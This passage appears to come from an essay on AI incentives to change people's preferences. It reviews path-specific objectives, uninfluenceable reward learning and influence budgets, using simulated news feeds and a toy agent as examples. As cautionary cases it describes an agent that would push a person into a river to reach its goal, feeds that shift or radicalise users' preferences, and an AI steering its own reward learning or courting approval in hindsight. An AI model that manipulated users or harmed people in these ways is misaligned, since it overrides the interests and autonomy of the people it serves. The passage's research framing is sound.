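All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that a feed would benefit from changing them. The experiment therefore shows how well the penalty works where the problem exists, but not how common the problem is.

### Removing the motive

Another approach is to let an AI change people's preferences but make sure it gains nothing by doing so. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if what the AI learns about its goal depends only on the world, not on its own actions. In the worst processes the paper describes, an AI may choose a policy certain to score lower on every goal it thinks it might have, because that policy steers what it learns.

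*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general way to remove such incentives. The designer first marks part of the world, such as people's preferences, as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The AI then scores each action as if the delicate part would develop in some default way whatever the AI did.

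They illustrate this with an AI that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the AI calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing has no benefit in that calculation, so the AI goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the AI will take the short way, because it can still respond to changes in the delicate part even though it doesn't plan to cause them.

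Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever the feed shows them. The method slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and it didn't make the feed's predictions noticeably less accurate. Even a feed that chose articles at random changed users' preferences somewhat, and an accurate feed changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics.

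The method therefore makes people safe only if their preferences are *stable*, in the sense that an AI is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions, but stability is hard to prove. If the posts that a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a feed designed only to show interesting posts can do a lot of damage.

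A system that ignores its effects on someone's preferences also ignores their regret. If Derek's assistant assumes that his preferences will develop as they would have without it, it will expect him to keep wanting to be a poet. It will therefore make him one, and it won't count his unhappiness as a reason not to. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way, and Carroll and colleagues list this method as an example of that objective.

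Ideally, the designer would set the baseline by choosing a trustworthy default policy and simulating how preferences would develop under it. Otherwise, the designer can guess how preferences tend to develop or assume that they stay the same. In the simulated feed, all three approaches worked about equally well, although the default policy was slightly better. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test the method on real people, who would be much harder to simulate.

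### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they propose limiting it. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have and those they would be expected to have under a baseline policy. The AI must keep each distance below a cap and the total within a fixed budget.

Unlike constrained real-time reward, the budget allows a tutor to get a child interested in history. It also doesn't give every possible self a veto. And it makes one kind of cheating harder, because an AI could no longer remake someone completely and then rely on that person's approval.

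However, the cap limits how far preferences are from the baseline at any one time, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit how quickly preferences change. An AI could therefore move preferences the whole permitted distance in a single step. The distance at every step also counts against the budget, so a lasting change keeps using it up. Suppose the budget is 10 and a music app gives someone a taste for jazz that puts them 2 units from the baseline. If each step is a month and the taste lasts, the budget is used up after five months, even if the app did nothing after the first.

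A distance also doesn't show whether a change is good, since good advice can have large effects too, as Byrnes pointed out. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. One is that an AI shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out the hotel website's false notice about its last room. Another is that people should approve of what happened in hindsight, but an AI could still use its budget to encourage that approval.

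Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance, how large the budget should be and what to use as the baseline. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline. Doing nothing would be a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already result from addiction or discrimination, since an AI that helped them would use up its budget. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and they report no experiments on people or in simulation.

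A company could estimate a baseline by giving a random group of users a different feed, much as Gauthier and colleagues did when they paid people to use X's chronological one. But this would measure only average differences between groups. If a feed pushed half its users towards one political party and half towards the other, the average might not change, and the feed would appear to be well within its budget.
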